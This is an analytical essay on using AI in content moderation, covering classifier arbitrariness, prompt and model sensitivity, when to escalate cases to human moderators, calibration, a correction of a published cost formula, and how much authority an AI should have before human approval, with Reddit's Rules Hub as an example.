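In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that roughly matched or exceeded the published classifier's accuracy and ran them on four collections of hateful and harmless texts. For 34% of the texts, at least two versions gave opposite answers. With 16 versions of another classifier, the figure was 24%.

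Gomez and colleagues overstate this when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. A text counts towards the 34% if even one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest, so the figure tends to grow as researchers train more versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. Where there was any conflict, the average split was about 86% to 14%, far from the even split of a coin flip. The texts were also hard, since several of the collections were designed to challenge such models. On three of the four, the published classifier was right only 58% to 68% of the time. By comparison, the human moderators on r/changemyview disagreed on 14% of comments, although the material was very different.

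But human disagreements at least sometimes have reasons behind them, so a user can argue with a moderator who reads a rule strictly, whereas nobody can give a user a reason for the seed. The problem only appears when several models are compared, so nobody can find it by examining the one model that the platform uses. The versions also sometimes disagreed on sentences that every human rater had labelled the same way. The rate of conflict varied by the group attacked. With the first classifier, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people got conflicting answers, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men.

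A platform that gives a written policy to a language model chooses the wording of a prompt rather than a training seed, but it can face much the same problem. Palla and colleagues' two versions of the same policy were almost equally accurate but produced different answers to some requests.

### Wording, speakers and versions

Small models can be extremely sensitive to wording. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the acceptable texts in one benchmark. That fell to 49% when the researchers reworded the instruction, and to 33% when they instead swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On another benchmark, the same swap cut Gemma 2 9B's false alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%. Qwen 2.5 7B's results varied much less.

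Those models date from 2024. Majumdar and colleagues tested newer ones with four levels of policy detail, from short labels to the full policy. On the 1,000 random posts, Gemma 4 made the same flagging decision at every level for 95% of posts, and Qwen 3.5 for 96%. Each model therefore changed its decision on 40 to 50 posts, in a sample where only about 27 broke the rules. Some of those changes were improvements, since the longer prompts contained information that the shorter ones left out.

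Case files may create a similar problem. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that language models are also sensitive to the length of their input and to where the relevant information appears in it. A model reading an agent's long file could decide differently depending on whether the user's clean record comes before or after the insult. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that giving models a personality type in the prompt also changed which texts they classified as hate speech.

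The speaker's identity can change the result too. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, by stating it or by using features such as dialect. Four language models changed some of their hate speech decisions, though the larger models were less affected. A change isn't always a mistake, because a reclaimed slur can mean something different depending on who uses it. But dialect is irrelevant to the rule when someone is complaining about a late train. Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance on non-English text among the reasons platforms rarely let these models work independently.

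Changing the supplier of a moderation system can have the same effect as changing the policy. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. For identical hate speech against "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service gave an average score of 0.42 and Mistral's gave 0.94. These scores aren't on a common scale, so a platform could remove some of the difference by choosing a suitable threshold for each service. Thresholds can't remove all of it, because Mistral's service also gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Mistral's service apparently responds to the group's name, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about the group. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models in their test no definition of hate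 speech, so a detailed policy might make such models' scores more similar.

Platforms don't always choose when to switch models. Google is retiring Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer that provides one of the signals in OpenWeb's system. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move to language models. A supplier can also change a model without saying so. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in what models would respond to, and large differences between models from the same company. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. These figures measure how often the models refused to answer, so they don't show how often judgments about users' posts changed.

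### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose a forum's members use a harmless phrase 1,000 times a year, and ten moderators share the work equally. If one of them mistakes the phrase for an insult, the forum wrongly removes about 100 comments. Now suppose a single model does all the work and has a one in ten chance of misreading the phrase. The expected number of wrong removals is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

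Human moderators would remove about one comment from someone who used the phrase ten times. A model that misread the phrase would remove all ten, which might be enough for a ban. If the phrase comes from a dialect, speakers of that dialect would bear nearly all of the harm, and moving to another platform that used the same model wouldn't help them.

Scattered errors are easier to notice than consistent ones, because users see the same phrase left up elsewhere and moderators reverse each other. They are also easier to reduce by majority vote. If three moderators each make mistakes independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%. Asking one model three times would do little about a phrase it reliably misreads. But moderators' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since people on the same team often share training and prejudices.

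A repeated error is easier to repair. One change to the prompt can correct every future decision about the phrase, and a search of the log can find the past ones. Correcting ten moderators takes longer, and some may slip back into old habits. So a single model is a reasonable choice if the team actively looks for its mistakes, but waiting for complaints is dangerous. Meta's bank removed copies of the Colombian cartoon even though almost every appeal succeeded.

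### Checking the same case twice

Precedents help moderators decide similar cases the same way, but a team also needs to measure whether they do. The most direct method is to have a second moderator review a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. With 200 comments and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Most comments are harmless, so the team should draw a separate sample from the flagged ones. Both samples should include cases that the AI decided alone, so that the team can compare its decisions with the moderators'. The team can also add a few comments that the second moderator decided months ago, to see whether that moderator's standards have changed.

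**Reference cases** have answers that the team has already agreed on, so the team can use them to test people and models against the same standard. Majumdar and colleagues built theirs by having two people label each post and a third resolve any disagreement. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it turns a split decision into a single "correct" answer. A moderation team could instead mark such a case as disputed and accept either answer. It should also include plenty of difficult cases, such as posts that closely resemble past violations. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, models generally agreed with each other less on such posts than on random ones. Whoever writes the prompt shouldn't see all of the cases, or the prompt may work well only on those.

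Before a team changes its model or policy, it can replay old cases through both the old and the new version. The team should compare individual decisions as well as totals. If each version removes 50 of 1,000 comments but only 30 of those removals are the same, 40 comments would get a different result, and someone should read them. After a policy change, some of the differences will be intended, and the team needs to look for the unintended ones. It helps to run the old version twice first to see how many decisions change even when the model and policy stay the same. The replay also has to use each case file as it was at the time of the original decision, since users may have deleted parts of the thread.

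At about a cent a post, running 1,000 cases through a model costs around $10, so the main expense is the time people spend reading the decisions that changed. A team that depends on an outside service should replay the cases before the old version shuts down. Testers can also use the same cases for the sensitivity analyses that Neumann and colleagues recommend. They might reword the policy, reorder the case file or rewrite a comment in another dialect, and check whether the decision changes when it shouldn't.

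**Practice queues** are meant to make new moderators more consistent before they handle live cases. Reddit announced one in March 2026 on r/modnews, its forum for moderators. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb, newcomers practise on real examples from their own subreddit, and experienced moderators can attach explanations to judgment calls. Discord's *Training and Onboarding New Moderators* similarly recommends teaching the history behind rules and past decisions, which newcomers can't learn from the rules alone. PiunikaWeb wrote about the queue before its release, so it had no results to report.

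This training could also teach newcomers to repeat the veterans' mistakes. A team can reduce that risk by recording each newcomer's answer before showing the explanation. If several newcomers independently give the same "wrong" answer, the veterans should reconsider the case, because ordinary members may well read the rule the same way.

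## When the AI should hand a case to a person

Once a team knows how often its model and its moderators get a certain kind of case right, it can work out which cases are worth a moderator's time. Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or expertise. Usually, the AI acts when it is confident and escalates when it isn't. That is a reasonable start, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do or whether a person would do any better.

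### The basic rule

Suppose the AI decides a certain kind of case correctly with probability $a_{AI}$, and a moderator does so with probability $a_H$. A wrong decision costs $L$ and a review costs $c$. If the AI decides, the expected cost is $(1 - a_{AI})L$. If a moderator decides, it is $c + (1 - a_H)L$. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

$$(a_H - a_{AI}) \times L > c$$

Suppose an error costs $10, a review costs $1, and the AI is right 70% of the time. If moderators are right 85% of the time, each review prevents $1.50 worth of errors on average, which is more than it costs. If they are right only 75% of the time, it prevents 50 cents' worth, and the team would do better to let the AI decide. Review breaks even when moderators are right 80% of the time. Any team that sets a threshold for review implicitly puts a price on a wrongly removed comment, though any such price is artificial.

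The difficult part is measuring how much better people are than AI. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Zefr, a company that checks whether videos are suitable for advertisers to appear next to, compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 videos. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and the best models 0.91. Human review cost $974, or about 65 cents a video. If F1 is treated as a rough stand-in for accuracy, having people review every video would be worth the money only if an error cost more than about $9. The human score may also be too high, because a senior colleague verified a sample of the reviews, which is an easier test than judging the same videos blind.

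Meta reports the opposite result. The company says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Wherever that is true, the left side of the inequality is negative, and escalation would cost money and add errors. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both claims could be right, since an average can hide large differences between kinds of cases. A team therefore needs to know the gap between AI and human error rates for the kind of case it might escalate.

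### Learning to defer

Training a model to choose when to hand a case to a person is called learning to defer. The method goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), in which a model can either answer or output "PASS" and leave the decision to a person. Older methods trained a model to withhold answers it was likely to get wrong, regardless of who took over. Learning to defer instead optimises the combined results of the model and the person. The model might therefore keep a hard case because people are even more likely to get it wrong, and hand over a fairly easy one because people almost never do.

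Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should give it. The rejector learns from samples of the expert's past decisions. This requirement is demanding for moderation because, although logs contain plenty of past decisions, the rejector also needs labels showing which of those decisions were right in order to learn where moderators are reliable. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such methods, uses content moderation as an example and says people can be expected to do better on toxic and satirical texts because they understand context. Each team would have to check that expectation.

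Handing a case over completely can also waste information the model has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which two yes-or-no features determine which of four categories is correct. The model has one feature and the expert has the other, so neither can always identify the category alone, and handing the case over only replaces one feature with the other. In moderation, the agent may have found the user's earlier posts, while the moderator knows the community's in-jokes. This is another reason to give the moderator the case file as well as the post.

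### When people disagree too

Under this rule, the AI's uncertainty does not justify escalating a grey-zone case, because people are uncertain too. If informed moderators split evenly on a comment, a second moderator will agree with the first only half the time, so a review costs a dollar and replaces one debatable decision with another. The reason to escalate such a case has to be authority or values, because the community wants the decision made by someone who is entitled to make it and will answer for it.

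In a worked example, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* assigns a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 to a review. Let $p$ be the share of people who would call the comment toxic, treated as the probability that it is. Leaving it up then has an expected loss of $5p$, and removing it has an expected loss of $1 - p$. At $p = 0.5$, where people disagree most, removal has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating the comment would not reduce the loss.

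The AI's lower-cost option costs the most at $p = 1/6$, where both options cost 0.83 and a review saves 0.33. So if the aim is to reduce costs, the best comments to escalate are those that about one person in six would call toxic. This assumes that a review settles the matter at no further cost, which is optimistic for a contested comment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* accordingly describes escalation as a shift of authority and liability that may not uncover any objective truth.

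A system may therefore need one signal for costly errors and another for contested comments. The same study tested a very cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments that several people had rated. The model's confidence was almost uncorrelated with how much the raters disagreed (−0.04). The researcher then asked the model separately about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measured how undecided it was across the answers. This second signal had a correlation of 0.60 with disagreement, but it was no better than random selection for choosing which comments to escalate to save money. It also failed to detect disagreement in a different collection of comments about hate speech, so a team would have to test such a signal on its own cases.

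When the AI escalates a case because it lacks the authority to decide, the escalation can still take little moderator time per comment if the answer becomes a precedent. If three moderators spend 20 minutes discussing a new question and their answer settles 200 later comments, that is 18 seconds of work per comment.

### Confidence and calibration

The basic rule depends on the probability that the AI is right, which most systems estimate from the AI's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Suppose moderators are right 95% of the time, and errors still cost $10 and reviews $1. The AI should then keep the cases it has at least an 85% chance of getting right. If it is right only 75% of the time when it is 90% confident, it will keep cases that it should pass on, and lose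 an average of $1 on each.

Models can be severely overconfident. When the cheap model in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* gave comments a 97% probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. The study also tested 14 larger models from 2025 and 2026 on 56 comments. The average gap between their probabilities and people's judgments ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few comments, the exact ranking is unreliable, but the models clearly shouldn't share a threshold for handing cases to a person.

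Teams can correct some of this by recalibrating. They group past cases by the model's stated confidence, check how often it was right in each group, and use that accuracy rate instead of the stated confidence. For the cheap model, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary comments from 33 points to 13.

Besides being well calibrated, a model has to be less confident on the cases it gets wrong than on the ones it gets right. On a forum where 3% of comments break the rules, a model that calls every comment acceptable with 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which comments to review.

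### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. Most of them work for Zefr. In their system, the language model must answer with one of four codes:

- 0: the content does not fall into the category.
- 1: it does.
- 2: the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear.
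- 3: the definition is inconclusive, because the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself.

The system then collects several clues about how reliable the answer is. Some come from the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible codes. If it gave "yes" 55% and "no" 40%, the margin is only 15 points, which suggests doubt. Another clue is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many codes. The system also records the model's own rating of its confidence, from 0 to 100, and whether the model used either of the inconclusive codes.

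The second model is a ridge regression, a simple linear formula. It uses cases with known answers to learn how much weight to give each clue, then estimates the chance that a new answer is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on cases they set aside for this purpose.

They tested the method on 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on the 1,500 videos in 12 languages that Levi and colleagues had used. For comparison, they also escalated cases using a single clue, such as the margin or the entropy.

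On text, the method worked well for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Compared with the best single clue, it cut escalations from 331 to 148 out of roughly 900 test cases, and the reported cost from $132 to $38. The chance that the system ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 84% to 93%.

The video results were mixed. For gpt-4o-mini, escalations fell from 107 to 80 and the reported cost from $37 to $22. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the reported cost fell from $51 to $40, but the second model was worse than a single clue at telling right answers from wrong ones (68% against 75%). The two Qwen models and the Llama model showed no savings over the best single clue. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so a few cases could change these results.

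### Why reasoning can make confidence less useful

Bachar and colleagues also had the language models write out their reasoning before answering. This raised the models' confidence without improving their calibration, so the main results don't include it.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on tests of models that answer questions about images. A common measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its final answer. Once the model has written several sentences leading to a conclusion, that conclusion is highly predictable, whether or not it is right. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches but the model answered 3, and its confidence rose sharply as its reasoning converged on the wrong number.

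Reasoning often made the answers more accurate, so giving it up can lead to more mistakes. Welch and colleagues found that a different measure still worked, which is to run the model ten times and count how many answers agree with the majority. For a moderation team, this multiplies the cost by ten, and it won't reveal a phrase that the model misreads every time. Another approach is to train the model to estimate its confidence better. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to estimate whether they can solve the problem before they reason, and whether their answer is right afterwards. This improved calibration on mathematics and question-answering tests, where answers are much easier to check than in moderation.

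### Checking the savings

The cost figures in *LLM Performance Predictors* need correcting. Let $M$ be the number of errors the system misses, $K$ the number it catches by escalating, and $U$ the number of correct answers it escalates unnecessarily. An error costs $e$ and a review costs $r$. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

$$C = eM + (r - e)K + rU$$

The formula subtracts the cost of an error each time the system catches one. The paper describes the result as relative to always trusting the language model. On that basis, always trusting the model should cost zero, and missed errors should add nothing, because always trusting the model would miss them too. But the paper lists the cost of always trusting the model as $127, the full cost of the 150 errors in the text test. The formula therefore counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving it out of the missed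 errors and then by subtracting its cost.

The plain cost is simply what the team pays for missed errors and for reviews, or $eM + r(K + U)$.

The published figures allow a rough recalculation. If 150 errors cost $127, each costs about 85 cents. The study sets the price of a review at about 64% of that, or 54 cents. The reported cost of $38 then implies that about 100 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong. The last column shows what the same escalations would cost if a review cost a tenth as much as an error.

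| Policy for gpt-4o-mini on text | Errors caught | Cases reviewed | Reported cost | Plain cost | Plain cost with cheap reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 | $127 |
| Escalate by best single clue | about 103 | 331 | $132 | $219 | $68 |
| Escalate by second model | about 100 | 148 | $38 | $122 | $55 |

At the study's own prices, the new method costs about $122, only slightly less than always trusting the model. By the same calculation, it costs between $128 and $164 for the other six language models tested on text, more than always trusting them. For gpt-4o-mini on video, it costs about $56, compared with $42 for always trusting the model.

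The savings disappear because reviews are so expensive in this study. At 54 cents a review and 85 cents an error, a review saves money only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the answers that the second model escalated were wrong, so escalation barely broke even. The double reward also led the researchers to set a threshold that sends too many cases to review, because their formula treats escalation as worthwhile once an error is more than 32% likely. A team that used the plain cost would escalate fewer cases and might save somewhat more.

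An appendix recalculates the costs for other price ratios, but its figures can't be right either. For gpt-4o-mini on text, the cost falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews become more expensive relative to errors. If the same cases are escalated, a higher review price can only increase the cost the formula gives.

The second model still improves on the single clues, because it caught about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. The last column shows how much this helps when errors are serious. All of these figures assume that reviewers correct every error that reaches them, but real reviewers miss some.

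### Reasons to escalate a confident decision

Some cases should go to a person even when the AI is fairly sure, because a mistake would be so costly. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and moderators are right 98% of the time. If an error costs $10, a review saves only 30 cents on average. If the case is a possible death threat and an error costs $1,000, a review saves $30 on average, which easily pays for the moderator's time.

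Severity and reach matter in deciding which cases a person should review. Meta ranks content for human review by how much harm it could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Users mainly report what annoys them, so many of those posts were minor or clearly acceptable.

Some sanctions are also hard to undo. A moderator can restore a comment, but a wrongly banned user may never come back, and an apology does little for someone the police have visited because of a mistaken report. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* listed two kinds of decision that would stay with people: final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts, and legally required reports to law enforcement.

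Novelty is another reason to hand a case to a person, because a model's past accuracy may not apply to a new kind of case. If a word acquired a hostile meaning last week, the model may confidently use the old one. The system can look for signs of novelty that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as the lack of a close precedent. It can also check for gaps in the case file. If the agent couldn't open the thread, its confidence about what the author meant shouldn't count for much, although trying the page again takes less effort than calling a moderator.

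Finally, the random samples that a team uses to measure consistency belong in the escalation system because they show moderators the AI's confident mistakes. If moderators check 500 of the 95,000 decisions that the AI makes alone in a day and find 10 errors, the AI is probably making around 1,900 errors a day. The team can also use the sample for recalibration.

### Who should receive the case

There is no settled practice for routing escalated cases. In October 2026, the Oversight Board asked for public views on how to route them in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), as part of new research that also draws on confidential access to Meta's latest system.

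Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases coded as having inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers as "Tough Calls", and using cases coded as having an inconclusive definition to prompt a policy update or retraining. The second route makes sense, because the people who write the rules should hear about unclear ones. The first is less convincing. If a transcript is missing, a senior reviewer won't have it either, so the case should go back to the agent, or to the user with a question. Seniority helps more when the evidence is available but hard to interpret.

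The codes roughly match two of the three diagnoses for hard cases, a missing fact and a missing rule, but none covers the third, a conflict of values. A model might file such a conflict under "inconclusive definition", and the rule writers would then need to recognise that they have to choose between the values as well as reword the rule. Bachar and colleagues found that removing the codes raised the overall cost of their predictions, but they didn't report how often the language model chose the right code.

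Expertise matters as well as rank, because someone who speaks the language or knows the subject may be right far more often than a senior colleague who doesn't. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) extends deferral to several experts, each with their own cost for each case, and treats the AI as one of those experts. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that sends content to reviewers with suitable language skills and subject knowledge.

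The basic rule also applies between human moderators. If a junior moderator is right 80% of the time on some kind of case, a senior one is right 90% of the time, and the senior's review costs an extra $3, passing the case up pays only if an error costs more than $30. A volunteer team can count its own time instead of dollars. It might reserve its most experienced members for bans and new questions, and let others handle borderline insults.

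### When there are more cases than time

A platform that receives 100,000 items a day and escalates 5% of them needs 5,000 human reviews a day. At one minute each, those take 83 hours, or more than ten people working eight hours without a break, every day of the week. If moderators spend three minutes reading each case file, the reviews take 250 hours. The largest platforms can review a far smaller share of their posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

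When moderators don't have time to review every case, a case that passes the basic rule may still not be worth escalating, because reviewing it means not reviewing another. The team should rank cases by how much money a review is expected to save per minute. A comment that takes one minute and saves $2 should come before a video that takes ten minutes and saves $8.

A common design uses two fixed thresholds: the system removes posts that score above the higher one, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this. First, the score is an average for posts of that type and doesn't show how much they vary. Posts with a middling score might all be mildly rude, so reviewing them changes little. Posts with a lower score might be mostly jokes with a few serious threats, and a person who can tell them apart is much more useful. Second,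 the number of posts and the number of available reviewers change during the day. Thresholds that suit a quiet morning can create hours of backlog during a breaking news story, and thresholds set for busy periods leave reviewers with too little to do when it's quiet.

Their alternative compares two quantities for each post. One is the harm expected if the AI's best guess stands for as long as people are likely to see the post. The other is the delay that one more review would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The system escalates a post only if the expected harm is larger, so it becomes more selective as the queue grows. In simulations, this did substantially better than methods that ignore the queue. They also reserve one place in the queue for a post that would teach the AI something useful, because the AI only learns from posts that people review.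 They assume that reviewers always recognise whether a post is harmful, so their model can't show whether tired reviewers with a long queue make more mistakes.

Delays in review matter because most people see a post soon after it appears. If a moderator reaches a heated comment two days later, the argument is usually over, and whatever the system did with the comment in the meantime was in practice the decision. A team should therefore choose deliberately what the system does with each kind of case while it waits for review, and count how many cases expire before anyone looks at them.

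## What the AI may do before a person approves

The team has to decide whether other users can see a comment while it waits for a moderator. This decision is part of the approval design, which specifies the AI actions that need a person's approval and whether that approval comes before or after they take effect. An agent's authority can range from only collecting facts to banning people on its own. Giving it more authority saves moderators time but also changes which of its mistakes they see.

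### From gathering facts to acting alone

Suppose a cooking forum bans personal attacks, and someone answers a recipe with "only an idiot would boil that". An agent with the least authority only gathers the facts. It does nothing that users would notice, and there is no action to undo. The comment stays up until a moderator decides, so any delay harms the person who posted the recipe. The agent's mistakes stay hidden when it leaves something out. For example, the two users may tease each other like this every week, but the moderator won't know that if the agent never opened the earlier threads.

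The agent could also recommend a decision. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Reddit was adding AI-suggested removal reasons. The comment still stays up until a moderator decides, and the moderator can ignore a bad suggestion. But if the moderator accepts it, the log records an ordinary human decision, so the team can't trace the mistake to the AI unless it stores the suggestion separately. A suggested reason can also be wrong when the removal is right, and the user then gets a misleading explanation.

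When the system flags comments for the queue, it influences which ones moderators look at. A flagged comment remains visible until a moderator acts on it, so delay still harms the person it targets. Moderators see the false alarms and can dismiss them, but they have no reason to look at a violation that the system missed.

Holding a comment until a moderator approves it makes the author bear the consequences of delay. Someone who asks how to rescue tonight's sauce has little use for an answer tomorrow. Releasing the comment later doesn't restore the author's chance to join the conversation. Wrongly held comments also stay hidden if nobody reaches them in the queue, and an author who gets no replies may assume nobody was interested.

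If the system removes the comment before a moderator reviews it, the author may get a notice and a violation on their record. A team can set held comments to go live if nobody reviews them within a day, but a removal stands until someone reverses it. Slow review therefore prolongs every wrongful removal. To undo a removal, the team has to clear any violation as well as restore the comment, because the violation could still count towards a ban.

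An AI with the most authority acts alone and records what it did. One moderator in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey leaves most of the work in two subreddits, each with millions of members, to AutoModerator and custom AI systems. No case waits for a person, but wrong removals and missed violations can go unnoticed unless someone reads the log or a user complains. People can find and reverse a repeated mistake only if the log includes the original text, the rule and the model version.

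Users don't always know that a system has acted against them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan created a new Reddit account to invite moderators to their survey, and Reddit's spam filter soon "shadowbanned" it for sending so many messages. A shadowban hides an account's posts without telling its owner. The researchers switched to a personal account over two years old, an option a newcomer would not have had.

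People can fix some mistakes while they are still drafting a post, which leaves no decision for a moderator to reverse. Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft against the community's rules and, according to PiunikaWeb, now warns people about forbidden links before they post.

### Who should bear the cost of waiting

Flagging and holding take the same amount of moderator time, so the choice between them depends mainly on who should bear the cost of the wait. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment breaks the rules. Let $h$ be the harm a violation does for each hour it is visible, and $g$ the cost of hiding an acceptable comment for an hour. Over a wait of $t$ hours, leaving the comment up has an expected cost of $pht$, and hiding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)gt$. Hiding it is cheaper when

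$$p > \frac{g}{g + h}$$

If a visible insult does four times as much harm per hour as a wrongly hidden comment, the system should hide any comment with more than a 20% chance of being an insult until a person reviews it. If a wrongly hidden comment does four times as much harm as a visible insult, the threshold rises to 80%. These thresholds stay the same however long the wait for review is, as long as both harms build up at a steady rate, because a longer wait increases both in proportion. But a post that reveals someone's home address may do most of its damage in the first few minutes, which is a reason to hide it even when the model's confidence is quite low.

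### Why the action matters

The same model, with the same confidence, should have different authority over different actions. The table suggests limits for an ordinary community.

| Action | What a mistake does | How far the team can undo it | What delay costs | Most the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Some readers skip a harmless post | Almost completely | Some readers see the post without a warning | Act alone with a log |
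| Removal | The author loses an audience | The post returns, but its readers may not | More people see a violation | Remove obvious violations, subject to later review, and hold or flag the rest |
| Temporary ban | A member misses several days | The team can lift it but can't give back the lost days | The user can keep posting | Hold the user's new posts and recommend a ban |
| Permanent ban | A member may leave for good | Partly, if the person comes back | Little, if a temporary ban is in place | Recommend, with two people approving |
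| Report to police | Officers may visit an innocent person | Hardly at all | Possibly a life, if a threat is real | Gather the facts and alert a person at once |

A permanent ban is rarely urgent because a temporary one can protect the community while moderators discuss the case. More generally, an action that is hard to undo can often wait if an easily reversible one is enough in the meantime. Reports to the police are harder because they can be both urgent and irreversible. The best answer is probably to have someone on call to approve them.

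These limits fail if small actions add up to a large one. Suppose a forum automatically bans anyone with three removals, and the AI can remove comments without approval. The AI can then ban someone by removing three of their comments, even if the table lists bans as needing approval. The forum could prevent this by counting only the removals that a moderator has confirmed.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

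Rules Hub lets moderators make many of these choices themselves. They write the rules in plain language, and the model interprets them. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Reddit's announcement that moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes matching content. They can preview the results before turning the system on and inspect logs afterwards.

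If "filter" means the same as in AutoModerator, Rules Hub hides a filtered post and puts it in the queue. The three settings would then correspond to flagging, holding and removing. Removing could fall under either of the two highest levels of authority, depending on whether anyone reads the logs. If a team plans to check removals later but never does, it has in effect let the model act alone.

Reddit tested Rules Hub in just over 700 communities for several months before opening it to all newly created subreddits on August 5, 2026. It planned a wider release for later in the year. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has over 100,000 communities, so the trial covered less than 1% of them.

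Starting with new subreddits is cautious because they have no AutoModerator setup to disrupt. But they also have hardly any old posts, so their moderators can't learn much from Rules Hub's option to test a rule on past content. Established communities have plenty of old posts to test rules on and past decisions to compare with the model's, although someone would have to check whether each mismatch is the model's mistake or a violation that moderators missed. However, Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

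Moderators have also complained that the system can handle too few rules. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, reports that a moderator on r/modnews called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is weak evidence because it describes one community, while Leibmann and colleagues found tens of thousands of different rules across Reddit, and the article doesn't identify the subreddit or the six missing rules. The article's byline also credits "Ray with my favorite human, Benjamin Scott", which suggests that an AI wrote at least part of it. The general complaint is more credible because Scott quotes Reddit's vice president of community as conceding that Rules Hub is "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, which is consistent with what Reddit says about larger communities.

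Two out of eight is the share of rules the system can enforce, and it doesn't show how accurately the system enforces them. Those two rules might account for most of the subreddit's removals or almost none. The other six may depend on something outside the post's text, such as how often a user has posted that week. Images could be another obstacle, since in March Post Guidance could scan the titles of image posts but not the images themselves.

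### What happens in the review queue

Flagging, holding and later review all depend on moderators working through a queue. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey is useful for understanding how they do this, but it can't show how often they decide correctly. The researchers looked for people who had posted in five forums about moderation in early 2025, then contacted the subreddits those people moderated. Each subreddit had to have at least two human moderators and 500 members. The researchers stopped after contacting 1,400 of the 1,646 eligible subreddits because an unrelated study conducted without consent had made Reddit communities distrust researchers.

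The 110 moderators who replied had an average of 5.1 years' experience and together moderated 408 subreddits. They may be more engaged than most moderators, since the researchers recruited them through forums where people discuss moderation. They also described their own habits, and those descriptions can differ from what they actually do.

All but four moderators used the queue. Their most common reason was to check posts that filters had hidden, because moderators can't review those anywhere else. Just over half worked through at least part of the queue in order. Some started with the oldest items, to be fair or to avoid leaving acceptable posts "in limbo". Others started with the newest, which helps stop a live argument but could leave old held posts waiting indefinitely if there is a backlog. A team that holds posts should therefore agree on an order or put held posts in a separate queue.

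One moderator said the queue usually had fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear. Ten minutes for 150 items is four seconds each, which may be enough to recognize obvious spam but not to read a case file. An approval process that assumes moderators review every item carefully would not work in this queue unless the difficult cases stood out.

The interface also affects what approval means. In the survey, 72 moderators used Reddit's mobile app, where they can approve or remove an item with a swipe but don't have the side panels that show context. If a case file appeared only on a computer, moderators would make many decisions without seeing it. Items also disappear from the queue after the first action, even if the moderator still needs to lock the thread or ban the user. One moderator who sometimes has second thoughts found it "tricky to backtrack". An easily reversible action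 should come with a button that reverses it.

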